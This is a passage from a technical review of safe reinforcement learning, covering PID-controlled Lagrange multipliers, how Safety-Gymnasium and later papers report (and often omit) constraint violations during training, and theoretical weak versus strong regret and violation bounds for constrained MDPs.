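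They then varied the integral gain K_I over several orders of magnitude in four environments, averaging four runs at each setting. The limits were 25 in PointGoal1, 50 in CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2, and 200 in DoggoButton1. In all four, adding the proportional term with a gain of 0.25 or 1 lowered the summed violations wherever K_I was below 0.1. At higher values, the fast integral term dominated. The results are presented as curves and scatter plots, which show the direction of the effect clearly but don't give a single percentage for its size.

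Raising K_I improved safety in DoggoGoal2, where the oscillations became smaller and faster and eventually disappeared, but much of the return was lost too. The toy model has a similar trade-off. Raising the step size from 0.02 to 0.1 brings cost below 25 at the eighth update instead of the twelfth, but the multiplier peaks at 31, about four times the required value, and cost then falls below 2.

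In DoggoButton1, a K_I of 0.1 made the penalty jump between its extremes during the first 500 updates. The algorithm weights reward by 1/(1 + λ) and cost by λ/(1 + λ), so when the penalty is near an extreme, the agent learns about only one of them. With K_I at 0.001 and a proportional term, the penalty was steadier and the agent could learn from reward at every update. The benefit was clearest in DoggoGoal2, where the proportional term produced combinations of high return and low summed violation that the rule without it didn't reach at any K_I.

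The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in DoggoButton1. In a separate test, the researchers raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 in PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 in CarButton1. With derivative control, cost rose towards the new limit more gradually and overshot it less. The slower rise would give a human supervisor more time to step in.

### The first violations still occur

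PID control makes violations shorter and less severe, but no update rule can prevent violations that occur before the first multiplier update. In these experiments, every agent began with random weights and a multiplier of zero, so if random movements break the limit, the agent breaks it at the start of training.

In the toy model, once cost has settled at 25, the proportional and derivative signals are both zero, so the integral part alone has to supply the 7.5. It starts at zero and gains 0.02 for each unit of excess cost. The policies above the limit must therefore contribute at least 7.5 / 0.02 = 375 units of excess in total, whatever K_P and K_D are. The run with the proportional term reaches about 375, the minimum. The old rule had reached 519 by the twelfth update.

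The damped run looks worse if we count unsafe policies. Its cost is still 26.3 at the twentieth update and never quite falls below the limit, so every one of its policies counts as a violation. The old rule produced long stretches of safe policies between its unsafe ones, so it would score better on this count even though it did more damage.

The two obvious ways to get below 375 are to use a larger K_I, which brings the problems above, and to start with a higher multiplier, which requires some idea of the right value. Stooke and colleagues made the starting value easier to choose by rescaling the cost part of each policy update so that it has the same size as the reward part when λ is 1. When they multiplied the rewards in PointGoal1 by 10 and by 0.1, the agents learned in nearly the same way each time. Without the rescaling, rewards ten times larger need a multiplier ten times larger, and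 the integral takes longer to reach it. With the rescaling, they suggest 1 as an obvious starting value, although they kept zero.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark that builds on Safety Gym, includes advice on these settings. A low starting multiplier delays the agent's exploration of safe policies. The proportional and derivative gains are supposed to stop the multiplier from oscillating, but too much proportional gain makes it oscillate, and too much derivative gain makes it oversensitive to noise.

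### Later work on tuning the multiplier

When the limit is tight and the first policies are very unsafe, the running sum becomes huge before the agent has had time to respond. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average that gives old violations less and less weight. This appears to leave a small permanent violation, because the average and the penalty would both fade to zero if cost stayed exactly at the limit. A true integral doesn't have this problem, which is why Stooke and colleagues keep one in their rule.

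PID control is less clearly worth its extra settings than Adam Stooke and his colleagues suggested. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared agents trained with a wide range of fixed penalties to agents whose penalty changed automatically. The best fixed penalty differed a lot from task to task, with no obvious way to guess it. Automatic updates matched the best fixed penalty on two navigation tasks and beat it on two others, but the plain update rule oscillated. PID control could calm the oscillation with careful tuning, but Spoor and colleagues argue that it "shifts the problem of stability rather than solves it".

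In experiments on eight tasks, Spoor and colleagues found no update rule that was consistently best. However, they tested only one PID configuration, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and no derivative term. With that K_P, the proportional term adds only 0.01 to the penalty when the cost is 100 above the limit. The 2020 experiments used proportional gains thousands of times larger. The two studies may scale their costs differently, but the Spoor experiments look like a weak test of proportional control.

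Although Spoor and colleagues study training stability, they mostly report results from the end of training. Their main comparison averages return and cost over the last 5% of each run, and they use the training curves to explain it. They argue that Lagrangian methods only approach the limit over time, so it may make more sense to deploy the best policy found during training. This is reasonable for an agent that learns in a simulator, but violations during training matter when a robot learns on a factory floor.

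*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* measures violations during training. It replaces PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates and corrects for drift in cost that the penalty did not cause. The table gives the share of violations during training on two tasks for four learning algorithms, two of which (DDPG and TD3) reuse stored experience.

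| Algorithm and task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG, CarPush | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

PID lowered the violation rate in seven of the eight cases and the average cost in all eight, but its violation rate was never below 45%. ADRC did better than PID in every comparison, though about a third were close, and its lowest violation rate was still 29%. The numbers are also noisy. For example, the plain multiplier with TRPO on RacecarGoal has a violation rate of 64% in this table, with a spread of 23 points, and 87% in another table of the same paper.

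Part of the remaining violation is deliberate, because ADRC accepts early violations in return for fewer later ones. It sets a moving target that starts at the agent's current cost and gradually falls to the limit, since a sudden large penalty early on tends to cause overshoot. For an agent with a steady cost of 100, a limit of 25 and a tightening speed of 0.1, the target is still about 80 after 10 units of time and 55 after 20.

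In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) try to make the penalty start earlier. They begin by noting that, for a fixed policy, the exact solution for the Lagrangian multiplier is zero when cost is below the limit and the maximum allowed value when cost is above it. Gradual updates avoid this jump but can oscillate. Adding a quadratic term is a common way to smooth the jump, but it still gives no penalty until cost exceeds the limit.

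The method adds the policy's average cost to a second average of cost, which gives more weight to episodes with a high return after the penalty is subtracted. The penalty starts when the sum exceeds the limit. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 15 and a weighted average of 20, the sum is 35, so the agent is penalized although its average cost is below the limit. The penalty therefore starts earlier for an agent whose high-reward episodes are also its dangerous ones.

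The proofs cover simple, table-based policies and describe where learning converges, including bounds on how far the final cost can exceed the limit and how much reward the method gives up. A weaker quadratic term tightens the first bound and loosens the second. For neural networks, Yu and colleagues rely on experiments. These include diagnostics of how well cost tracks the limit during training, but the main result concerns average performance. The method earned more reward than a human baseline in 6 of 18 settings of HASARD, a vision-based benchmark, with average cost within the limit in all six.

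Another group of methods puts the correction into the policy's objective. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note that early in training the agent estimates future cost poorly and the multiplier usually starts small, so the agent can keep choosing actions with high reward and high cost. They use an augmented Lagrangian, which makes the effective penalty max(0, λ + ρ × (estimated cost − limit)), where ρ is a fixed strength. The second part grows with the current excess, much like a proportional term. Stooke and colleagues had already noted that older quadratic penalties have a similar damping effect, but Cheng, Yuan and colleagues apply theirs to individual actions. The penalty still depends on the cost estimates, which are least reliable when the agent has seen the fewest accidents.

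Penalties that vary by state are harder to keep stable. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state, as Feasible Actor-Critic does. The network makes oscillation worse, partly because it generalises from hazards to the safe areas next to them and penalises those too. The paper uses an augmented Lagrangian to stabilise the multipliers and proves that they converge under standard assumptions. Like most proofs about multipliers, this one covers the end result of training and does not limit the violations that occur before then.

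## Safety-Gymnasium and what papers report from it

By 2023, Safety Gym had become awkward to use because it connected to the MuJoCo simulator through mujoco-py, a package that received no updates after 2021. A group based mainly at Peking University rebuilt the benchmark as *Safety-Gymnasium*, which connects to MuJoCo directly, and released it with SafePO, a library of algorithms.

### What it kept and what it added

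Safety-Gymnasium has Safety Gym's three robots (Point, Car and Doggo), its three tasks (Goal, Button and Push) and its hazards, vases, pillars and gremlins. Its designers changed the physical settings of Point and Car because both robots oscillated too much, so PointGoal1 costs from the two benchmarks aren't strictly comparable.

Safety-Gymnasium adds two robots to the navigation tasks. Ant has four legs with two joints each, and Racecar steers with its front wheels like a car. In the new Circle task, the robot earns reward for driving around a circle but incurs a cost on every step it spends beyond a boundary that cuts off part of the circle. In the new Velocity tasks, simulated walkers, runners and swimmers earn more reward the faster they go, and get a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. Other additions include tasks with camera images, tasks in which several agents each control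 part of one body, and a task in which two robot hands throw and catch a ball while some finger joints must stay within a narrow range.

SafePO contains 16 algorithms. Six ignore cost, including PPO and TRPO. Five adjust a Lagrange multiplier, including the PID method from 2020. The last five, such as CPO, mostly try to restrict each update to policies that satisfy the constraint.

### What its result tables contain

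One table compares SafePO's versions of four algorithms with older implementations. Two more give scaled results for single-agent and multi-agent tasks, with reward as a fraction of an unconstrained algorithm's reward and episodic cost as a multiple of the cost limit. The last gives unscaled reward and episodic cost for all 54 environments. The numbers come from 10 evaluation iterations with several random seeds and a cost limit of 25.

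None of these tables includes a measure that covers all of training, such as the cost rate, the total number of unsafe steps or the share of training episodes above the limit. Ray and colleagues had recommended reporting return, episodic cost and cost rate for each run, but *Safety-Gymnasium* reports only the first two.

The closest thing to a training measure is a bar chart that sorts episodic costs during training into classes from "Strongly Safe" to "Strongly Unsafe" and gives the share in each class. PPO-Lagrangian has a larger share of episodes at both extremes than CPO, which stays closer to the limit. The PID version has a smaller Strongly Unsafe share than PPO-Lagrangian. The cost rate doesn't show these swings. But the chart pools 46 single-agent tasks, so you can't tell from it how many unsafe steps an algorithm took on any one task.

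Leaving out violations during training matters most on the velocity tasks, where the final results look best. PPO-Lagrangian's cost there is 98% lower than PPO's, and its reward is 45% lower. With the Ant robot, PPO breaks the speed limit on 944 of 1,000 steps and PPO-Lagrangian on about 5. But SafePO starts the Lagrange multiplier at 0.001, so the penalty has little effect until the agent's speeding raises the multiplier. The tables don't show how long the agent took to learn to stay under the limit.

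Averages can also hide violations by the trained policies. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports that all the safe algorithms keep their average cost within the limit on velocity tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost averages 24.4 over the six single-agent velocity tasks, but on the Humanoid task it is 59.85, more than twice the limit of 25. The navigation tasks are harder, and PPO-Lagrangian's final cost exceeds 25 on 15 of the 40.

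Implementations of the same algorithm can produce very different costs. On CarButton1, CPO's final cost is 1.75 times the limit in SafePO, but 3.65 and 3.30 times the limit in two older libraries. FOCOPS's final cost is 1.21 times the limit in SafePO and 6.02 times in its original code. Costs copied from another paper's table are therefore a poor basis for comparison.

Adding a training measure would have taken little work. A Lagrangian algorithm needs the cost of each training batch to update its multiplier, and SafePO can already plot more than 40 quantities during training, so the only remaining step would have been to add up the costs.

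Leaving out the total is defensible while agents learn in simulators. But *Safety-Gymnasium* anticipates a shift towards training agents directly in the real world, where it calls safety concerns "paramount", and the total matters most for that kind of training.

### A penalty fixed in training and adjusted for testing

The papers discussed from here on are a small, hand-picked group. They show how researchers report results from these tasks, but not how common each practice is.

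Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, used the Push tasks of the original Safety Gym. Their learning agent picks a nearby point, called a subgoal, for the robot to reach. A planner then looks for a smooth path of waypoints that starts at the robot's position, stays a set margin away from every obstacle and ends as close to the subgoal as possible. A third component drives the robot along this path.

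The planner handles the obstacles with a penalty weight λ, much as a Lagrangian agent does. A simple case shows why the weight matters. Suppose the agent puts the subgoal at the centre of a hazard, the margin is m, and the path ends at distance x from the centre. If smoothness is ignored, the planner minimises:

x² + λ × (m − x)²

The first term is the squared distance to the subgoal, and the second is the penalty for coming too close. The minimum is at x = λm / (1 + λ). With λ = 1 the path ends halfway into the margin, and with λ = 9 it ends 90% of the way out. For any fixed λ the path stops inside the margin. If the planner keeps raising λ while the penalty is above zero, the endpoint moves towards the edge.

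Yang and colleagues used a fixed weight λ during training and let the planner adjust it at test time. They fixed it to speed up computation and increase exploration, and they state that this leads to some safety violations during training. The speed concern is plausible because the method needs 0.083 seconds per step on average at test time, against 0.00017 seconds for CPO and the Lagrangian methods. At 0.083 seconds per step, 10 million steps would take more than nine days if simulated one at a time.

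The main results table shows the final policy's performance in 50 test episodes, with four training seeds. The method pushed the box to the goal in 84% of episodes on PointPush1 and 58% on CarPush2, with average costs of 0.00 and 0.25. CPO, which had the highest success rates among the other methods, succeeded in 77% and 38% of episodes, with average costs of 5.04 and 41.58.

Yang and colleagues plot cost during training, with four tasks in the main text and the two hardest in an appendix. They show smoothed averages and give no total. They start their own method's curves at 1 million steps to account for the separate training of the component that drives the robot. This is more careful than many papers are, although that training took place in an arena with no obstacles to hit.

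Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in violations between training and testing to the adjustable λ. They are probably right, but the test also replaced the agent's random choice of subgoal with its average choice, and removing randomness can lower cost too. A test with λ still fixed would have separated the two effects.

The table therefore describes a system that did not exist during training. This is fine for a robot that learns in simulation and is then switched to its careful mode. The researchers tried something similar by transferring a policy to a real robot arm, which pushed a box to its goal in 8 of 10 layouts without touching a hazard. But the near-zero costs are not evidence that the method learns safely.

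### Counting labels but not violations

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) studies a harder problem, in which the agent is told neither the cost nor the limit and only receives labels marking stretches of its behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. In the experiments, a program with access to the true cost assigns these labels, and it rejects an episode from the moment its total cost passes the limit of 25.

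A neural network then estimates which steps made the episode unacceptable. It gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the estimated probability that the episode is still acceptable. If every step gets a factor of 1 except one that gets 0.5, the probability is 0.5. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the bad step has a cost of 0.69 and the others have a cost of 0. The designers want at least 90% of episodes to be acceptable, so they limit the average total cost to −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. PPO-Lagrangian can then treat the task as an ordinary constrained problem.

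After training, Low and colleagues ran each policy for 100 episodes in separate test environments, with eight seeds for each task. On PointCircle1, their method had an average cost of 16.2, compared with 21.5 for PPO-Lagrangian with access to the true cost. On most tasks, their method met the cost limit of 25 without access to that limit.

For each task, the same table also gives the number of episodes that needed a label, because human judgement is expensive. PointCircle1 needed 5,830 on average. Its episodes last 500 steps, so the 10 million training steps make 20,000 episodes, of which more than a quarter were labelled. Each rejected episode was a real violation during training. The table reports the total number of labelled episodes but not the total number of training violations, even though the method already records some of them.

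A count of rejections alone wouldn't give the true violation rate, because Low and colleagues chose the episodes about which the network was least certain. But an exact count was possible, because the program that made the labels knew the cost of every step. The table also omits any violations in the stored data used to train the network before the agent began to learn.

### The end of training, and a paper that counts the rest

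In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) reject the usual limit of 25. They argue that no collision is acceptable where any collision would be a catastrophe, and that a positive limit confuses the definition of the problem with a setting that researchers tune. They use a limit of zero for every algorithm in their main comparison.

A cost limit of zero causes problems for the older methods. Cost cannot fall below zero, so the Lagrange multiplier can only grow. CPO spends much of its time in recovery steps. The new algorithm calculates the largest cut in predicted cost that one update could make, requires the update to achieve 75% of that cut, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward.

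The main results are averaged over the last 50 episodes of training and five seeds. The agent was still learning from these episodes, so they include its random exploratory moves and are a stricter test than episodes without randomness. But each run lasts 20 million steps, or 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, so the table covers only the last 0.25% of training. Wagner and colleagues state that they assume training takes place in simulation or a controlled setting, and that safe exploration is outside the scope of their paper.

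Several papers keep to the limit of 25:

- *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares methods on Goal and Button tasks and judges them by whether they find a policy that satisfies the constraint. Its own method does this better than the alternatives, but the learned policy still breaks the limit often, in exchange for higher reward.
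- *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses eight tasks. It first checks which methods meet the limit and then compares reward among those that do. This resembles the Safety Gym ranking rules, except that the cost rate no longer breaks ties.

*SafeDreamer* (2023), like LAMBDA, learns a model of the environment. Its experiments on five *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks use front and rear cameras and a modified description of the robot's state. An agent that can see behind itself can avoid hazards more easily, so its costs aren't directly comparable with those of other agents on tasks of the same name.

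Here are the details for the four works with the clearest descriptions of their tests:

| Work | Where the headline cost comes from | Seeds | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety-Gymnasium* | 10 evaluation iterations | Several | 25 |
| Yang and colleagues | 50 test episodes of the final policy, average actions | 4 | 0, but marks only costs above 10 as unsafe |
| Wagner and colleagues | Last 50 training episodes | 5 | 0 |
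| Low and colleagues | 100 test episodes after training | 8 | 25 |

Researchers can count violations during training on these tasks. The 2026 study of ADRC counted them on tasks including RacecarGoal, which uses a robot that *Safety-Gymnasium* added, and even the study's own method broke the limit in at least 29% of training episodes.

The ADRC percentages look much worse than a final cost just under 25, which may be part of the reason so few papers report them. Researchers may also copy the format of their benchmark, and the *Safety-Gymnasium* tables have no column for training.

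### How exploration cost drops out of the results

Tables of the final policy's results leave out exploration completely. In the Wagner experiments, an agent could break the limit in each of its first 19,950 episodes and stay within it for the last 50, and its row in the table would show no violations. Evaluation after training also leaves out exploration, whether it uses 50 episodes or 100. More test episodes make the estimate of the final cost more precise, but they add no information about costs during training.

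During training, an agent of this kind typically chooses an action at random from a bell curve whose centre and width come from its network. Many tests instead use the centre, or average action, every time. Suppose the average path passes a hazard with 10 centimetres to spare, and the random choices shift the path sideways with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. About one pass in six then clips the hazard in training, but none do in the test. Testing with average actions is the right way to predict the behaviour of a deployed robot that will also use them, but it can make a policy look safer than it was while it collected data.

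Researchers smooth training curves to make them easier to read, but smoothing can hide the worst violations. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and an agent's episodic cost is 10 at every point on the curve except one, where it is 220. A 20-point moving average turns that spike into a bump only 20.5 high, so the smoothed curve never crosses the limit, although the agent's cost reached almost nine times that level. Smoothing hardly changes the area under the curve, so a reader could in principle recover the total cost by measuring it, but nobody does that by eye.

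**Averages over seeds** can similarly hide unsafe runs. If four agents have a cost of 10 and a fifth has a cost of 85, the average is 25, which meets the limit. In *TraCeS*, the comparison method RLSF has an average cost of 20.4 on the Hopper task, under the limit, but the standard deviation across its eight seeds is 44.2. Since costs can't be negative, at least one agent must have a cost above 100, more than four times the limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results. This is a sensible way to limit the effect of outliers on reward, but for safety it discards the quarter of results with the highest costs, which a cautious reader would most want to see.

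A measure that counts only violations of the limit ignores every unsafe step below it. A limit of 25 is also more lenient in shorter episodes. It allows 5% of steps to be unsafe in a 500-step Circle episode, compared with 2.5% in a 1,000-step episode.

Wagner and colleagues use stricter measures, which show that an algorithm can meet the cost limit on average while far exceeding it in some episodes. On the harder Goal task with the Point robot, their algorithm has an average cost of 18, which would comfortably pass the usual test. But only 68% of its episodes were free of unsafe steps, so the other 32% must have averaged about 56 unsafe steps each, more than double the limit.

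They also reran the older algorithms with a limit of 15 instead of zero. On the easier tasks, the agents used the extra allowance and became much less safe but earned hardly any more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly got worse.

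## Proofs that let safe episodes offset unsafe ones

Few result tables include violations during training, but theorists who study CMDPs count them in every episode and prove upper bounds on the total amount by which an agent exceeds the cost limit while it learns. However, the early proofs for Lagrangian methods bounded a total in which a very safe episode could offset an unsafe one.

### Regret and violation over K episodes

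The proofs concern small problems. Take a CMDP with 20 states, 5 actions and episodes of 5 steps. The agent knows these numbers and the cost limit d, but it doesn't know the rewards, the costs or how its actions move it between states. Before episode k it chooses a policy πₖ, runs it for one episode and records what happened. After K episodes, theorists compare its policies with π*, the best policy that meets the limit:

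weak regret = Σₖ (R(π*) − R(πₖ))

weak violation = Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d)

Terms in both sums can be negative. The strong forms count only the positive ones:

strong regret = Σₖ max(0, R(π*) − R(πₖ))

strong violation = Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the agent runs two policies for one episode each, the first with an expected cost of 50 and the second with an expected cost of 0. The weak violation is 25 − 25 = 0, and the strong violation is 25 + 0 = 25. If the agent alternates between the two policies for 1,000 episodes, 500 of those episodes have an expected cost of twice the limit. The weak violation is still 0, but the strong violation is 12,500.

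Regret can cancel in the same way, because a policy that ignores the limit can earn more reward than π*. If π* earns 10, the unsafe policy 14 and the overcautious policy 6, an agent that alternates between the last two also has zero weak regret. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar agent to show that an algorithm can have zero weak regret and still be unsafe in every second episode. It adds that driving too carefully in the next episode doesn't make up for crashing a car into a wall.

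The Safety Gym cost rate also lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. The figure of merit that Stooke and colleagues used in their PID experiments doesn't, because it is the strong violation computed from measured costs instead of expected ones. Some papers, including *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024), call strong violation "hard" violation.

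Theorists usually state bounds as growth rates. If the total violation over K episodes grows like √K, the average per episode shrinks towards zero, and running 100 times as many episodes cuts the guaranteed average tenfold. If the total grows in proportion to K, the average does not shrink. These rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be very large.

### Why the usual proof covers only the average policy

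Under the standard multiplier rule, the new multiplier is at least λₖ + α × (C(πₖ) − d), which rearranges to:

C(πₖ) − d ≤ (λₖ₊₁ − λₖ) / α

When we add this up over all K episodes, every multiplier except the first and the last cancels. If the first multiplier is zero, the weak violation is at most the last multiplier divided by α. The algorithm can cap the multiplier, and the bound then grows like √K when α is proportional to 1/√K. A full proof must also handle errors in the estimated costs.

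This argument understates the violations in the toy run from the discussion of PID control. After 45 updates with a step size of 0.02, the multiplier was 7.66, so the weak violation was 7.66 / 0.02 = 383. The two violations had a combined excess of 560, but the overcautious policies between them reduced the weak total by 177.

To bound the strong violation this way, we would have to add up only the increases in the multiplier, and that sum keeps growing when the multiplier oscillates. If the oscillation never fades, each cycle adds to the strong violation while the weak violation stays within the same bound.

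The mixture policy draws one of the K policies at random and runs it for a whole episode. A small weak violation does bound how far this policy's expected cost can exceed the CMDP's limit. In the alternating example, its expected cost is 25, so it meets the limit. But the agent never ran a policy with a cost of 25 during training, and if an engineer deployed the mixture afterwards, half of its episodes would still have a cost of 50.

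### Linear programs give the strong bound

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyses both kinds of total for four algorithms. All four are optimistic, meaning that the agent keeps a range of plausible costs and rewards for each action in each state and plans as if the most favourable values were true. This encourages it to try actions it knows little about. It also makes the agent underestimate costs until it has more data, so these algorithms violate the limit.

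Two of the algorithms, OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus, re-solve the whole constrained problem before every episode. They treat the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each step as an unknown. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these unknowns, so the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve.

Every policy the program produces meets the limit in the agent's optimistic model, so it can exceed the real limit by no more than the model's error. That error shrinks roughly like 1/√k as data accumulates, and the sum of 1/√k over K episodes is about 2√K, or 200 for 10,000 episodes. The argument bounds each episode's excess separately, without using safe episodes to offset unsafe ones. Both algorithms have strong regret and strong violation of order √K.

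The other two, OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP, use a Lagrange multiplier to turn cost into a penalty. This leaves the agent with an unconstrained problem, which it can solve by working backwards from the last step. This approach needs much less computation, but Efroni and colleagues could prove only weak bounds for it. They believe this limitation is "not an artifact of the analysis", since the underlying optimisation method has only weak guarantees. They left open whether a Lagrangian method could have a strong bound.

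The question matters in practice because most deep safe reinforcement learning uses multipliers. A linear program for the 20-state problem has 500 unknowns in the smaller version and 10,000 in the larger one. No one can write such a program for a robot with continuous sensor readings, because its states can't be listed.

### Lagrangian methods without cancellation

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) gave a partial answer in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, has strong regret and strong violation of order √K.

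With an ordinary multiplier λ, the penalty for each unit of cost is the same however unsafe the policy is. If λ is slightly too low, the agent's best policy may be very unsafe, and if λ is slightly too high, it may be very cautious. OptAug-CMDP uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds η × (C(π) − d) to λ.

With λ = 5, η = 1 and a limit of 25, the penalty per unit of cost is 0 at a cost of 20, 6 at 26 and 10 at 30. It rises steadily as the cost goes further over the limit, so the best response stays close to the limit.

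The algorithm also raises η in proportion to k^2.5. The proof shows that λ grows at most in proportion to k, and that the excess in the agent's model is at most about λ/η. The excess in episode k is therefore at most of order k/k^2.5 = 1/k^1.5, and its sum stays finite no matter how many episodes are run. The √K in the violation bound comes from errors in the learned model.

OptAug-CMDP needs a policy that is already strictly below the limit, and the designer must know at least a lower bound on its slack, which is how far below the limit it stays. The agent runs this policy for a while before it starts to explore. Müller and colleagues give the example of a policy that always keeps a race car inside the track but may drive arbitrarily slowly.

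The algorithm also has to solve a harder planning problem in every episode, which it does by solving a series of ordinary ones. With the theorem's settings, the bound on the number of ordinary problems in episode k grows like k⁵, so doubling k multiplies the bound by 32.

### Damping the oscillation in 2024

In 2024, Müller and colleagues removed the need for a known safe policy and for the computationally demanding planning step. They made two small changes to the simple multiplier method, giving the agent a bonus for acting randomly and shrinking the multiplier by a small fraction at the start of every update.

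These changes, called regularisation, give the problem a single stable solution. The proof tracks the distance from the current policy and multiplier to this solution, and shows that each update multiplies it by a factor just below one, apart from small errors. The policies themselves therefore approach the solution, a property called last-iterate convergence, whereas in the unmodified method only their average does.

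Regularisation shifts the solution slightly away from the true optimum, and weakening it reduces the shift but also dampens the oscillation less. The best compromise that Müller and colleagues found gives strong regret and strong violation of order K^0.93. This was the first sublinear strong bound for an efficient method of this kind, but it is very weak, since cutting the guaranteed average violation tenfold would take about 10¹⁴ times as many episodes.

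If the strong violation is at most V, then at most V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. Ignoring constants, a K^0.93 bound is about 380,000 for K = 1 million episodes, so up to 38% of them could exceed the limit by 1 or more. For an excess of 0.1, the formula allows 3.8 million bad episodes, more than the whole run contains. A √K bound would allow 1,000 episodes with an excess of at least 1, or 10,000 with an excess of at least 0.1.

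The simulated results look much better than the theorem's guarantee. The simulations use a random CMDP with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, built so that high reward tends to come with high violation, because oscillation appears only when reward and safety conflict. Müller and colleagues tried six settings for each algorithm and reported the best, averaged over five runs. They chose these settings by experiment because those in the theorem need many episodes to show any benefit.

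The unmodified Lagrangian algorithms did better on the weak measures, and the regularised versions did better on the strong ones. The cost of the unmodified algorithms kept swinging above the limit for as long as they ran, and a larger learning rate made the swings faster but not smaller. Their strong regret could look sublinear in the plots, but Müller and colleagues conclude that it must grow linearly because the swings don't fade.

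### A multiplier with two values

A few months later, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) reached order √K in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. After each episode, their algorithm, CPD-PO, sets the multiplier to zero if the policy's estimated cost meets the limit and to a fixed maximum if it doesn't, rather than adjusting it gradually.

The maximum is (H + 1)/ρ, where H is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is the largest slack any policy can have. A mixing argument shows why this is enough. Suppose an unsafe policy exceeds the limit by v. If we mix it with the safest policy in the right proportion, the mixture exactly meets the limit, so it can't earn more than π*. The unsafe policy can therefore earn at most v × H/ρ more than π*.

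With H = 5 and ρ = 0.5, a policy that exceeds the limit by 0.2 can earn at most 0.2 × 10 = 2 more than π*, but the penalty subtracts 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. Because 12 is greater than 10, any policy that exceeds the limit has a lower return than π* after the penalty.

After the penalty, no policy can do better than π*, apart from estimation errors that shrink with data, so the regret has no large negative terms that could cancel positive ones. A bound on the ordinary sum therefore also applies to the strong one. The penalty's small surplus, 0.4 in this example, lets Stradi and colleagues bound the violation too.

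A penalty that jumps between two values would disrupt many learning algorithms. CPD-PO avoids this by updating its policy with a method designed for losses that an adversary can change from one episode to the next. The algorithm doesn't need a safe policy, but it does need the value of ρ, which a designer may not know. The paper is entirely theoretical.

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses a similar inequality for a simpler problem, in which each decision doesn't affect the next situation. A policy can beat the safe optimum only in rounds where it exceeds the limit, and by at most a fixed multiple of the excess. A bound on strong violation therefore also limits how much regret the unsafe rounds can cancel.

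### Zero violation with a known safe policy

The algorithms described so far all allow some violation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that an agent can avoid violations if it starts with a strictly safe policy. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, so it plans as if each poorly known action had the highest cost consistent with the data.

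At first almost every policy looks unsafe, so the agent runs the known safe policy. Suppose the limit is 25 and this policy has an expected cost of 5. The agent keeps running it until its pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost falls below 15, halfway between the two. From then on, it uses a linear program to pick the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

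A pessimistic agent could get stuck, because it can't learn that an action is safe without trying it. Liu and colleagues counter this with a larger reward bonus for poorly known actions, which pushes the agent to explore within the set of policies it considers safe. This set grows as the agent gathers data.

All K policies meet the limit with a probability that the designer can set as close to 1 as desired. Regret is still of order √K, but its main term is divided by the known policy's slack. If that policy had a cost of 24 instead of 5, the slack would be 1 instead of 20, and this term would be 20 times larger. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves, for a related setting, that regret must depend on the slack for violation to grow more slowly than √K.

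OptAug-CMDP assumes the same knowledge and still allows violation of order √K. Its advantage is that, as a Lagrangian method, it doesn't need to solve a linear program.

Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that is given the cost of some safe policy but not the policy itself. They use a multiplier and have the agent aim for a cost slightly below the limit, with a margin that shrinks as it learns. The total violation stays below a constant no matter how long the agent trains.

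But this result uses the weak form, so an agent could satisfy it and keep alternating between unsafe and overcautious policies. The constant is also very large because it includes a number of episodes proportional to H⁴S³A divided by the slack squared, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For the 20-state problem with a slack of 1, that is 25 million episodes before further factors, and the theorem guarantees little about shorter runs.

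### Near-constant strong violation in 2026

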